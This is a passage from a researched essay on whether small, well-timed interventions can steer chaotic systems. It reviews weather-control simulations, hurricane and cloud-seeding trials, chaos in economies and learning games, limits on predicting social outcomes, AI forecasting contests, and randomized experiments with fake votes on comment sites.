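In both cases the researchers produced a change in the direction they had chosen in advance. But they calculated each push from the exact state of a simulated storm, then tested it on the same storm with the same equations. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) object that earlier work of this kind assumed unlimited predictability, so it could not reliably identify small pushes that exploit chaos. For a six-hour experiment, assuming exact knowledge of the storm's structure is probably the more serious problem. Henderson, Leidner and colleagues acknowledged this when they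 presented the hurricane experiments at a conference, saying that small changes may control the atmosphere if it is "observed and modeled sufficiently well".

Hoffman and colleagues also proposed using the calculation to warn of disasters. If a change smaller than the observation errors can turn a mild forecast into a catastrophic one, forecasters can't rule out that the real atmosphere already differs from their estimate in that way. Anyone trying to steer the weather with so small a change has the same uncertainty about the atmosphere's actual state.

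### The control simulation experiment

Miyoshi and Sun dropped part of this unrealistic assumption in a 2022 control simulation experiment, in which one simulation stands in for nature and the controller never sees that simulation's true state. The procedure for Lorenz's three-variable system is as follows.

1. Every eight time steps, the controller receives readings of the three variables with random errors of typically about 1.4. An ensemble Kalman filter combines them with earlier forecasts to produce three equally plausible estimates of the state. After this step, the typical error is 0.32.
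2. The controller runs a forecast from each estimate, in the most successful settings for about four loops around a wing.
3. If no forecast crosses to the other wing, the controller waits for the next readings. If at least one crosses, it acts.
4. It compares a forecast that crosses with one that doesn't. If all three cross, it looks for one that stays among forecasts from earlier starting times. It then scales the difference between the two forecasts down to a fixed size, such as 0.05, and at each of the next seven steps pushes nature by that amount toward the one that stays.
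5. New readings arrive, and the cycle starts again.

Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 simulations of 8,000 steps for each combination of settings. Control rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half loops, close to the average time before an uncontrolled system changes wing. Pushes of 0.02 were usually too small. With four-loop forecasts, pushes slightly above 0.04, or about 3 percent of the typical observation error, worked even when the controller could change only Y or only Z.

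That percentage describes a single push, but the controller makes seven per cycle and often acts for many cycles. Seven pushes of 0.05 in the same direction add up to 0.35, which is comparable to the error in the controller's estimate of the state. When Miyoshi and Sun left out the pushes that failed to prevent the next change of wing, control with small pushes became much less successful, so even those pushes had contributed.

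The controller also made its forecasts with the same equations and constants as the simulated nature, so the experiment includes uncertainty about the state but no model error.

### Control as the reverse of forecasting

In data assimilation, forecasters repeatedly correct a model with observations so that it follows nature. The control simulation experiment uses the same mathematics to repeatedly correct nature so that it follows a chosen run of the model. Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, calls this correspondence the duality principle and treats control as synchronizing nature with the model.

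Weather centres correct their models several times a day, all over the globe, to keep them close to the real atmosphere. By the same principle, steering the weather might take similar corrections to the air itself, to keep the atmosphere close to a chosen simulation.

Miyoshi also notes a case where the correspondence seems to fail. A controller can keep Lorenz's system in one wing by pushing only Z, but a forecaster who observes only Z loses track of the system. The equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign, so Z behaves identically in the two wings and the forecaster can't tell which one the system is in. A controller that pushes only Z can still identify the wing from its readings of X and Y, which may partly explain the difference. Miyoshi aims for a theory of control beyond the predictability limit, but the worked case has only three variables.

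### Preventing extremes with limited options

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, moved to a system with 40 variables. Each represents an unspecified weather quantity at one of 40 evenly spaced points around a circle of latitude, and changes according to

dXₖ/dt = (Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂)Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + 8

The first term carries disturbances around the circle, the second acts like friction, and the 8 is a constant outside force. Errors double in about 2.1 days and can grow in 13 independent directions. Sun and colleagues called any value above 14.217 an extreme event. The uncontrolled system crosses that threshold about twice a year.

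The controller received noisy readings every six hours and made ten forecasts. If any forecast contained an extreme, it pushed the system four times before the next readings. With forecasts of four days or more and pushes with a combined size above about 0.1, it prevented nearly every extreme in 100 simulated years. For comparison, the typical error in its estimate of each variable was 0.2. Pushes in random directions did not reduce the number of extremes. Hiding half of the variables made little difference, but taking readings once a day instead of four times clearly lowered the success rate and required more pushing.

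These successes came from pushing all 40 points at once, which nobody could do to the real atmosphere. When Sun and colleagues pushed only the point where they expected the extreme, they prevented a little over 60 percent of extremes. Pushing one random point prevented about 20 percent.

Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*, raised the share of extremes prevented by pushing a single point to 94 percent. Once a day during an alert, their controller tests a steady push at each of the 40 points in ten forecasts. It then picks the point for which the worst of the ten forecasts is mildest. When it pushed two points at a time, it prevented 99.4 percent of extremes.

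Part of the improvement came from stronger intervention. The steady push had a strength of 1.6, a fifth of the outside force at that point, and Mitsui and colleagues say this is not particularly small. When they limited the total effort to what Sun and colleagues had used, their method prevented only about 45 percent of extremes. With half the variables hidden, the success rate of single-point control fell by as much as 26 percent.

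They also found that the result for a particular event could be very sensitive to the strength of the push. In one case, raising it from 1.21 to 1.22 led the controller to choose a different point, and the highest value that followed changed drastically. But the success rate over many events varied smoothly with strength. Someone using the method could therefore know fairly well how often it works and still be wrong about whether it will work on the next event.

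*Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control* (Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of choosing a push. It first uses an ensemble to find one candidate location and strength. The controller then simulates 40 variations on this candidate and combines them, giving the most weight to those with the best results. On the 40-variable system, the combined method left 2.5 percent fewer values above a threshold of 12 than the ensemble step alone, with pushes about 13 percent smaller.

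Kuroki and colleagues also tested the combined method on a simplified model of atmospheric flow with 16,384 grid points, where the controller could change only one point at a time. They tried to reduce the wind in a small target region during runs of about ten days. Across eight such regions, the combined method generally achieved lower peak winds than the older one, with smaller average pushes. The researchers left the effects outside the target region and the effects of model errors to future work. They write that there is no established method yet for designing small local pushes that reliably steer such flows.

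### Drying the air around a cyclone

Sawada and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first control simulation experiment with a realistic weather model. They simulated an idealized tropical cyclone over a uniform ocean, on a grid with points 5 km apart. From 101 simulations with slightly different initial humidity, they picked one at random to represent the real atmosphere and used the other 100 as the controller's ensemble.

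The controller acted every hour for three days. Each time, it forecast one hour ahead and calculated where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Higher central pressure generally means a weaker storm. The researchers tried six versions, which confined the drying to smaller and smaller areas. In five of them, the storm weakened and its strongest surface winds fell substantially, but the version with the most tightly confined drying failed.

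Drying was most effective about 250 km from the cyclone's centre, near where air was about to feed the tall clouds around the eye. The area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of ocean cooling. But the drying was strong, removing about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air, which is equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 percent. Chemical films on water have cut evaporation by up to 50 percent in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work in the sea under a cyclone. A crew would also have to move the treatment as the storm changed.

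The controller had much better information than any real forecaster. It received wind readings accurate to 0.1 metres per second and temperatures accurate to 0.1 °C every 10 km across the region, and it used the same model that generated the simulated weather. Sawada and colleagues studied one storm and did not estimate how often the method would succeed.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on chaos. Water vapour supplies a cyclone's energy, so removing it should tend to weaken the storm even without fine calculation. All six versions used locations the method had selected, so they don't show what the same amount of drying would have done elsewhere.

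### Weather Jiu-Jitsu and Hurricane Sandy

Another group proposes pushing much earlier, so that the atmosphere has more time to amplify the push. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) suggest using small, precisely timed changes to redirect droughts, floods, heatwaves and freezes. Calculating the best time, place and size for a push in a full atmospheric model is impractical, according to *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), so the group looks for shortcuts. In *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2026) look for sensitive places using finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly neighbouring parcels of air separate over a set period, and then test pushes there in Aurora, an AI weather model.

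Huang and co-workers applied this approach to Hurricane Sandy in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026). They started the AI model, Aurora, from the weather of 23 October 2012, six days before Sandy came ashore in New Jersey, and chose three sites between 500 and 1,500 km from the storm. Within 300 km of each site they changed the temperature and humidity once, as if cloud seeding had frozen up to 60 percent of the water vapour.

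Seven days later, the simulated storm was 323 km from its position in the unchanged forecast, further out over the Atlantic. Most of that shift came in the last two days. The two tracks were only about 36 km apart after five days, but Sandy was then reaching a region where a small difference in position decided whether a trough of low pressure would draw it toward the coast. In five trials with randomly chosen sites, the interventions shifted the storm's position by 30 to 135 km, with an average of 98 km.

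The perturbations were very large, although the paper's title calls them small. They warmed the air by 13 to 21 °C, and Huang and co-workers put them at about 1,000 times what cloud seeding can do today. Reducing the radius of each site from 300 to 100 km cut the storm's shift to 18 km. When Huang and co-workers assumed that seeding froze 10 percent of the vapour, which they consider nearly realistic, the storm moved only 9 km.

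The evidence that Lyapunov exponents identify the best sites is also limited. Three other ways of using the exponents to choose sites near or upstream of the storm gave shifts of 92, 55 and 27 km, all below the average for random sites. The exponents were negative at the three successful sites, which means that air was converging there. Huang and co-workers therefore attribute the large shift to the sites' position in the winds that steered Sandy and to the sensitive region that the storm reached later, rather than to chaotic growth at the sites.

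In another experiment, the researchers changed the air over the North Pacific on the sixth day of the forecast, and a day later Sandy was 617 km from its original position. Judged by distance alone, this change was nearly twice as successful as the one that sent the storm out to sea, but it moved Sandy in the wrong direction, west toward the interior of the United States.

Part of that movement may not be realistic. The storm shifted by 223 km almost at once, although the sites were at least 5,400 km away. A disturbance would have to travel at least 900 km per hour to cover that distance in one of Aurora's six-hour steps. Aurora doesn't enforce physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and Huang and co-workers acknowledge that changes this large may lie outside its training data. Aurora is also one of the models in which Selz and Craig found that very small differences don't grow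 quickly, so using smaller pushes would not make its results more trustworthy.

MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel raised a more general doubt in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*. As in the pinball example, a weaker push has to come earlier, when the outcome is harder to predict, and Emanuel doesn't know where the best compromise lies. He also noted that Sandy's altered track came dangerously close to Nantucket and Cape Cod, and that people who suffered from a diverted storm would sue. Huang replied that the study aimed to show a measurable shift, and that a working system would have to correct the storm's course repeatedly.

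### A chosen direction or only a large effect

The studies differ in whether the researchers chose a target for the system beforehand and in how much information their controllers had to gather.

| Study | Direction chosen in advance? | When the pushes came | What the controller knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Yes, less damage or a new position | Once, at the start | Exact state and equations |
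| Miyoshi and Sun | Yes, stay in one wing | Seven per cycle during alerts | Noisy readings, exact equations |
| Sun and colleagues | Partly, any state without an extreme | Four per six hours during alerts | Noisy readings, exact equations |
| Mitsui and colleagues | Partly, any state without an extreme | Continuously during alerts | Noisy readings, exact equations |
| Kuroki and colleagues | Yes, less wind in one region | Repeatedly, at one point each time | Noisy readings, exact equations |
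| Sawada and colleagues | Yes, a weaker storm | Up to 72 times, once an hour | Dense and accurate readings, exact model |
| Huang and co-workers | No, only the distance counted | Once per experiment | Same model and starting state with and without the push |

Every controller that worked from noisy readings pushed repeatedly. The researchers who used single pushes knew the simulated atmosphere exactly, and the one push that acted over a week was not aimed at a chosen outcome. None of the experiments tested a controller whose model differed from the atmosphere it was steering. They therefore support feedback control with a very good model, but provide little evidence that a single timed push would work in the real atmosphere.

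It is easier to find where a weather system is sensitive than to steer it to a chosen outcome. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a search, using the AI model FuXi, for the initial changes that grow fastest over five days in twelve cyclones. The changes also grew substantially in a conventional weather model, which suggests that they weren't just a product of FuXi's faults. They strongly affected the forecast tracks, but the search didn't aim for any particular track.

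One way to control the direction is to act over a period too short for chaos to matter much. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) describes a method that uses a weather model to measure how each small initial change affects a later quantity, such as rainfall. As long as the effects stay proportional to the changes, a computer can add them up and find the combination that gives the desired amount. The method fails once chaotic behaviour dominates, so getting a predictable result means giving up most of the amplification.

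### Seeding real hurricanes

According to the same paper, no study has succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world. The best-known attempt began on 16 September 1961. Sawada and colleagues recount that an aircraft carrying eight canisters of silver iodide flew into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther that day. Another aircraft then measured less wind energy nearby. The US government set up Project STORMFURY the following year to develop the idea.

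Silver iodide freezes supercooled water, which is water that stays liquid below its normal freezing point. The project's scientists expected the heat from this freezing to strengthen the clouds just outside the eyewall until they formed a new, wider eyewall. They expected the winds to then slow, as a spinning skater does when extending their arms. Aircraft seeded four hurricanes, including Esther, on eight days between 1961 and 1971. On four of those days, the winds fell by 10 to 30 percent.

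Project STORMFURY's hurricane seeding looked promising until scientists learned more about unseeded hurricanes. Willoughby and colleagues concluded in *Project STORMFURY: A Scientific Chronicle* (1985) that hurricanes contain too much natural ice and too little supercooled water for seeding to work as planned. Unseeded hurricanes also often form a second eyewall and weaken, as the project expected seeded ones to do, so the scientists could not reliably distinguish the effects of seeding from natural changes.

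Eight days are too few to overcome this problem. Suppose that winds in unseeded hurricanes fall by at least 10 percent on three days out of ten. If the days are independent, there is about a one in five chance that four or more of eight seeded days would show such a fall, even if the seeding did nothing. The project could not easily collect more cases, because few hurricanes came within reach of its aircraft while staying a safe distance from land.

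### Randomized cloud seeding

Trials that aim to increase ordinary rain or snow can use many more cases, and researchers can decide at random when to seed. The Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program ran a randomized trial on two neighbouring mountain ranges between 2008 and 2014. Whenever both had suitable clouds, researchers randomly chose one to seed with silver iodide from generators on the ground and used the other for comparison. The main analysis found 3 percent more snowfall with seeding, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 28 percent of the time.

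Israel's trials show how long uncertainty about cloud seeding can last. Researchers reported about 15 percent more rain in the first randomized trial, from 1961 to 1967, and the country seeded clouds for decades. A second randomized trial, from 2013 to 2020, found an increase of only about 2 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

Seeding has physical effects under the right conditions. Huang and co-workers cite estimates of 5 to 15 percent more precipitation over areas of 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. But Miyoshi and Sun point out that seeding works only in air that already holds more water vapour than it can normally keep, and that its relevance to severe weather is unclear. A 5 to 15 percent increase was hard to detect in the trials, even when the experimenters knew exactly when and where they had seeded, because rain and snow vary so much from storm to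 storm.

A push designed to grow through chaos would be even harder to test. In Wyoming, the researchers knew that any effect should appear within hours on the range they had seeded, and they could compare it with a similar range nearby. The effect of a Weather Jiu-Jitsu push would appear days later and perhaps thousands of kilometres away, and researchers would have no similar comparison. Huang told Gizmodo that the group hopes eventually to try steering a storm over the open ocean, far from any populated coast.

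Suppose the pushes in such a trial moved storms 50 km north on average, and forecasts of the storms' north–south position were typically wrong by 200 km. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the researchers would need about 250 storms with a push and 250 without. The Atlantic has about 14 named storms a year, so the trial would take more than 35 years even if every storm were suitable.

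Natural variation in the weather could hide a steerer's interventions from others, but it would also make it hard for the steerer to learn from them. Without a model accurate enough to make field trials unnecessary, the steerer would need decades of results to find out whether its interventions worked.

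## How predictable social outcomes are

We have no equations for society like those for the weather, so anyone trying to steer a society must infer from records how people behave. Many social outcomes are hard to predict, but that doesn't mean societies are chaotic. An outcome may instead depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. In that case, measuring the present more precisely won't help predict it, as it would in a chaotic system, and a small intervention won't necessarily grow into a large effect.

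### Tests for chaos in economic data

The direct test is to estimate the Lyapunov exponent from a record. An analyst finds two dates when the system was in nearly the same state and measures how quickly its later states diverge. This requires a long record. Suppose we have 50 years of quarterly figures, or 200 observations, and count two quarters as a match if they fall in the same tenth of each variable's range. If one variable describes the economy, a typical quarter has about 20 matches. If it takes five variables, the expected number is 0.002, and we would need 25,000 years of data to expect one match. The magnetic ribbon needed only one variable, and enough readings could be collected in under an hour.

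Noise can also look like chaos. Suppose an economy is stable, so that any difference between two states halves every quarter, but it also receives random shocks of about 0.01. If its states in two different quarters differ by 0.001, the states one quarter later will typically differ by about 0.014, because each receives its own shock. An analyst who ignored the shocks would mistake this for fourteenfold growth of the initial difference. A change in the rules between the two dates, such as a new central bank policy, can also make the histories diverge for reasons unrelated to sensitivity to the starting state.

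*Is There Chaos in the World Economy?* handles the noise with a formal test that gives the estimated exponent a margin of error. Applied to several countries' records of total output, the test rejected a positive exponent in many cases. This fits the traditional view that business cycles come mainly from outside shocks. According to the paper, small samples, heavy noise and unsuitable filtering of the data could have affected the results. Total output also combines millions of decisions, so it could be orderly even if some markets within it were chaotic.

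Financial markets produce far longer records. Sandubete and Escot (2020), in *Chaotic signals inside some tick-by-tick financial time series*, report signs of chaos in some records that include every price change. But they write that clear evidence of chaos in real economic data is still missing, more than four decades after economists first built chaotic models.

### Chaos in models of learning

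It is much easier to show that simplified societies can be chaotic. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who repeatedly play a game with 50 possible moves each. The computer draws the payoffs at random and then keeps them fixed. Each player gives every move a score Q, and updates it after each round:

Q′ = (1 − α)Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

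Players choose each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ). The constant α is the rate at which players forget, and β sets how strongly they favour moves with high scores. Experimental economists have found that rules like this describe fairly well how people learn simple games.

In Galla and Farmer's model, when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss, both settled on a fixed strategy. With long memories and less directly opposed interests, they often kept changing strategy forever. Galla and Farmer knew the equations, so they could calculate the Lyapunov exponents directly, and found chaos in a large range of settings. A move might be popular for a while and then almost vanish, with the probability of playing it falling as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, as prices in financial markets do.

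Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. If the players' payoffs are unrelated and each has very many moves, play settles down only when

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. The more players there are, the faster they must forget, or the more weakly they must respond to past success, for play to become steady. In competitive games, the usual alternative is chaos.

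By contrast, players whose interests largely agree and who have long memories settle on one of several stable outcomes, depending on where they start. This may be more useful than chaos to someone steering them covertly, because an early intervention could determine which outcome they reach, and that outcome would then last on its own.

These models make chaos in markets plausible but don't establish it. In them, every player learns by the same rule and the game never changes. The formula for many players was derived for games with infinitely many possible moves, but when Sanders and colleagues simulated five players, they could simulate only four possible moves for each. Parameter values measured in experiments with people fall near or within the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few possible moves.

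If real markets did behave this way, a record of past play might not reveal it. Galla and Farmer point out that chaos with many independent variables is practically indistinguishable from noise. A player trying to predict it from similar moments in the past would need an impossible amount of data. They conjecture that there are games that no learning method can master, a limit that would apply to AI systems as much as to people.

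### The same songs with different winners

Social outcomes can also be unpredictable without chaos. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, later known as Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could download songs they didn't know. Some participants chose without any information about other people's choices. The rest were split into several groups and saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group had the same songs and started with zero downloads, so the researchers could watch the same market develop more than once.

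Different songs were most popular in different groups. When the researchers made other people's choices more prominent, the gap between hits and failures widened and success became harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A later version with 2,930 participants gave similar results.

A standard mathematical model shows how this can happen. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first song's share eventually settles, with equal likelihood, anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If someone secretly adds one download to the first song at the start, its chance of finishing ahead rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the songs have already reached 50 downloads each, the same extra download raises the chance only to about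 54 percent.

In this model, the early push is small and well timed, and the steerer knows which outcome it favors, but it still fails one time in four because the newcomers' choices remain random. Real listeners also care about quality and may notice or resist a false count, so measuring how well such a push works in practice requires experiments with manipulated rankings.

### Poor data or real chance

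Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to work out how much of this uncertainty better data could remove. They divide the causes of success into skill, which covers all the lasting qualities of a product and its promoter, and luck, which covers everything else. A forecaster who knew the skill exactly would achieve

R² = 1 − (variation among cases of equal skill / total variation)

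An R² of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

They tested real predictions on 852 million Twitter posts containing links, all from February 2015. The task was to predict, before anyone had reacted, how many times other users would share each post. The best program reached an R² of 0.48 on the posts with the fullest information, which means its typical error was still 72 percent as large as if it had always guessed the average. The poster's past success by itself predicted almost as well as all the information combined. Information about the content gave an R² below 0.05, even when it included how well the same link had done before.

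This result alone can't separate luck from missing data. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users, where they knew everything except the chance events along the way. Each user who received a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. When all posts were equally catchy, a perfect forecaster could reach an R² of 0.93. When catchiness varied by 15 percent between posts, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each post's exact catchiness, probably because catchier posts spread further but much more erratically. Errors in estimating catchiness reduced the accuracy further.

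The exact limit depends on the simulation, which leaves out features such as the tendency of friends to form clusters. R² is also sensitive to the few posts that spread very widely. Still, the simulation shows that when things spread by chance, the outcome can be very uncertain even with complete knowledge of the starting conditions.

Totals are easier to predict than single cases. An earlier Twitter model that Martin and colleagues discuss explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts, yet its predictions were almost exactly right on average. Someone trying to steer a social system therefore can't count on any one message spreading, but can predict the overall result of sending many thousands fairly well.

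Predictions also improve a great deal once a post has begun to spread, because things that are popular early tend to stay popular. Martin and colleagues set such predictions aside because they don't show how to create a success. But a steerer that uses feedback could release many messages and use these predictions to choose which to promote, although it would have to accept whichever messages people happened to like.

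Rich data on individual people may not help much either. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used detailed records of children and their families, collected since the children's birth, to predict six life outcomes. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple model. The errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so a better algorithm would probably have made little difference with the same data. We can't tell from the results whether the missing information was something researchers could have recorded or something that hadn't happened yet.

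### People who react to forecasts

A forecast can fail because people respond to it. Suppose 10,000 people would visit a beach on a public holiday if nobody published a forecast of the crowd, but one person stays away for every two visitors forecast. If the forecast is 10,000, only 5,000 people will come. A forecast of 6,667 would be correct, because 3,333 people would stay away. A forecaster can therefore allow for the reaction, but has to know how strong it is.

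A hidden steerer avoids this problem by keeping its forecasts private, but people still react to the changes its pushes cause. A rival campaign that sees its support slipping in one district may spend more there without knowing why it slipped.

### AI forecasters catch up with people

Despite these limits, skilled forecasters can make useful predictions about many political and economic events, and AI systems have recently become about as good at it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning system's developer estimated that it had taken less than 150 hours and a couple of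 thousand dollars to build, so the opponents of anyone trying to steer events can also get forecasts this good.

Metaculus also compares bots with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. They still have some advantage as individuals, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot.

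A third comparison provides weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. However, its claim that professionals still lead the Metaculus comparison by a large margin doesn't fit the 2026 results.

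Good Judgment also raises the possibility that AI systems copy the market. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and cited market-based trackers in its explanations. Copying can't explain all of AI systems' accuracy, because some AI forecasters have made money by betting against market prices. But a system that copies prices can be accurate even if it can't identify what moves them, which would make it a poor guide for someone who wants to intervene.

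### How far ahead forecasts reach

Accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead. Hindustan Times cites research from 2015 in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* describes a three-year tournament on world politics in which thousands of forecasters became more accurate as new information came in. Their confidence rose at about the same rate and exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percent. So good forecasters usually know how uncertain they are, which would help someone trying to steer events decide when an intervention is not worth the risk.

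Social outcomes differ in how far ahead they can be predicted, so these results don't give society a single horizon like the atmosphere's two weeks. A small company's share price may be unpredictable a day ahead, while a country's population is fairly predictable ten years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) looked for any topics on which long-range political forecasts might succeed. To give forecasters a fair chance, it covered national borders and the possession of nuclear weapons, which change slowly and rarely. If only one border in a hundred changes during some period, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 99 percent of the time, but somebody who wants to bring about a change learns almost nothing from that record.

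The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them over several years. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust slightly, a method that may also fail when conditions change quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one. A steerer who substantially changed a society would move it further from the past conditions on which the steerer's forecasts depended.

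### Predicting the effect of a push

Even a perfect record on ordinary questions would leave out what a steerer most needs to know:

effect of a push = chance of the outcome with the push − chance without it

An AI that correctly gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning may still be unable to tell which of two advertisements would help. As in the storm example, it is also possible to estimate an effect well without forecasting the outcome well. A campaign that shows an advertisement to a random half of a mailing list can measure its effect on those people even if it can't predict the election.

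Astral Codex Ten distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A conditional question might ask how likely a weak economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 US elections. It could be more likely than if they lose simply because an already weak economy helps them win. A causal question asks whether their winning would weaken the economy. Steering requires the causal answer, and an AI that acts on the conditional one might push in the wrong direction.

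About a year before the blog post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

A forecaster can turn conditional forecasts into causal ones by adding the other relevant conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and varying only the one of interest. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but not for a computer. This method works only if the list includes every condition that matters and the estimates are very precise. Suppose a push raises the chance of an outcome from 50 to 51 percent. If the AI's estimates with and without the push are each typically wrong by 5 percentage points, and the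 errors are independent, the difference between them is typically wrong by about 7 points, far more than the 1-point effect.

Predicting the effects of interventions is also harder to practice than forecasting events. Developers can restrict a bot to information from before some past event, ask it for a forecast, and repeat this as often as they like to improve its method. They can't do the same for an intervention nobody made, because history contains only the outcome without it. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, in which they can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and see what follows. This should show whether an AI that predicts events well also predicts the effects of interventions well, at least in a world with fixed rules.

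### Simulating a population

A steerer might try to build a simulation of a real society that it could rerun from the same starting point. It could give a language model descriptions of many different people, ask how each would respond with and without a particular message, and add up the answers. This method would not need equations of human behaviour, and outsiders would not see the trial runs.

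Such a simulation is useful for steering only if it gets the difference between the two sets of answers right. A model that has learned what various groups usually think can reproduce the results of an opinion poll and still be wrong about what would change their minds. Running a larger simulation reduces only the random part of the error. If about half the population supports a proposal, comparing two groups of 10,000 simulated people gives a random error of about 0.7 percentage points, and comparing two groups of a million gives about 0.07. But if a message raises support by 2 points among the simulated people and would lower it by 1 point among real people, the larger simulation will only make the steerer more confident of the wrong answer.

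The steerer can check the simulation against experiments on real people. These checks are most informative about messages similar to those already tried, in conditions that haven't changed much, and much less informative about a single intervention at an unusual moment.

People also influence one another after they receive a message. A simulation that questions them separately leaves out this influence, which led different groups in the Music Lab to pick different winning songs. Including it would make the simulation more realistic, but the winner would change from run to run, so the steerer could at best learn each song's odds of winning and how much an intervention would shift them.

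## Experiments and natural events with a single small push

Researchers can measure how much one small intervention shifts the odds among real people by randomly withholding it from some cases. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor did this with a single false vote per comment on a news website where users vote comments up or down. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Observatório da Imprensa reports that 4,049 comments received a false upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received a false downvote, and the rest received neither.

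The first person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and these comments finished with scores 25 percent higher on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary by one of the experimenters, explains that some users followed the false downvote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The upvote effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

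These percentages describe small numbers of votes. UPI (2013) reports that users viewed the comments more than 10 million times but voted only 308,515 times, or about three times per comment. One false vote was equal to about a third of the real votes an average comment received, and a 25 percent rise was less than one extra vote.

### The same vote on another site

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, a much larger site. Every two minutes for several months, a program picked a new post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, the program's upvotes raised the final score by 11 percent on average and its downvotes lowered it by 5 percent.

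A separate experiment on 96,486 comments found almost the opposite of Muchnik's result. Upvotes did not significantly raise the average score, while downvotes lowered it by 37 percent. Glenski and Weninger suggest that visibility explains the difference. The site in Muchnik's experiment listed comments by time, but Reddit ranks them by votes and normally displays only the top 200, so one early downvote can hide a comment from people who might have countered that vote. The comment results call for some caution because the group sizes differed far more than they should under random assignment, with 35,704 upvoted comments and only 28,952 untouched ones.

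Someone who had learned on the first site that false downvotes have no effect would therefore have been wrong to expect the same on Reddit. This is ordinary model error, since the push was the same but the two sites had different rules for displaying comments.

### Early success on four websites

In the vote experiments, a tiny push typically produced a tiny response. *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of larger pushes on four sites. The results below exclude the experimenters' own contributions, and most of the details come from *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (Healy, 2014).

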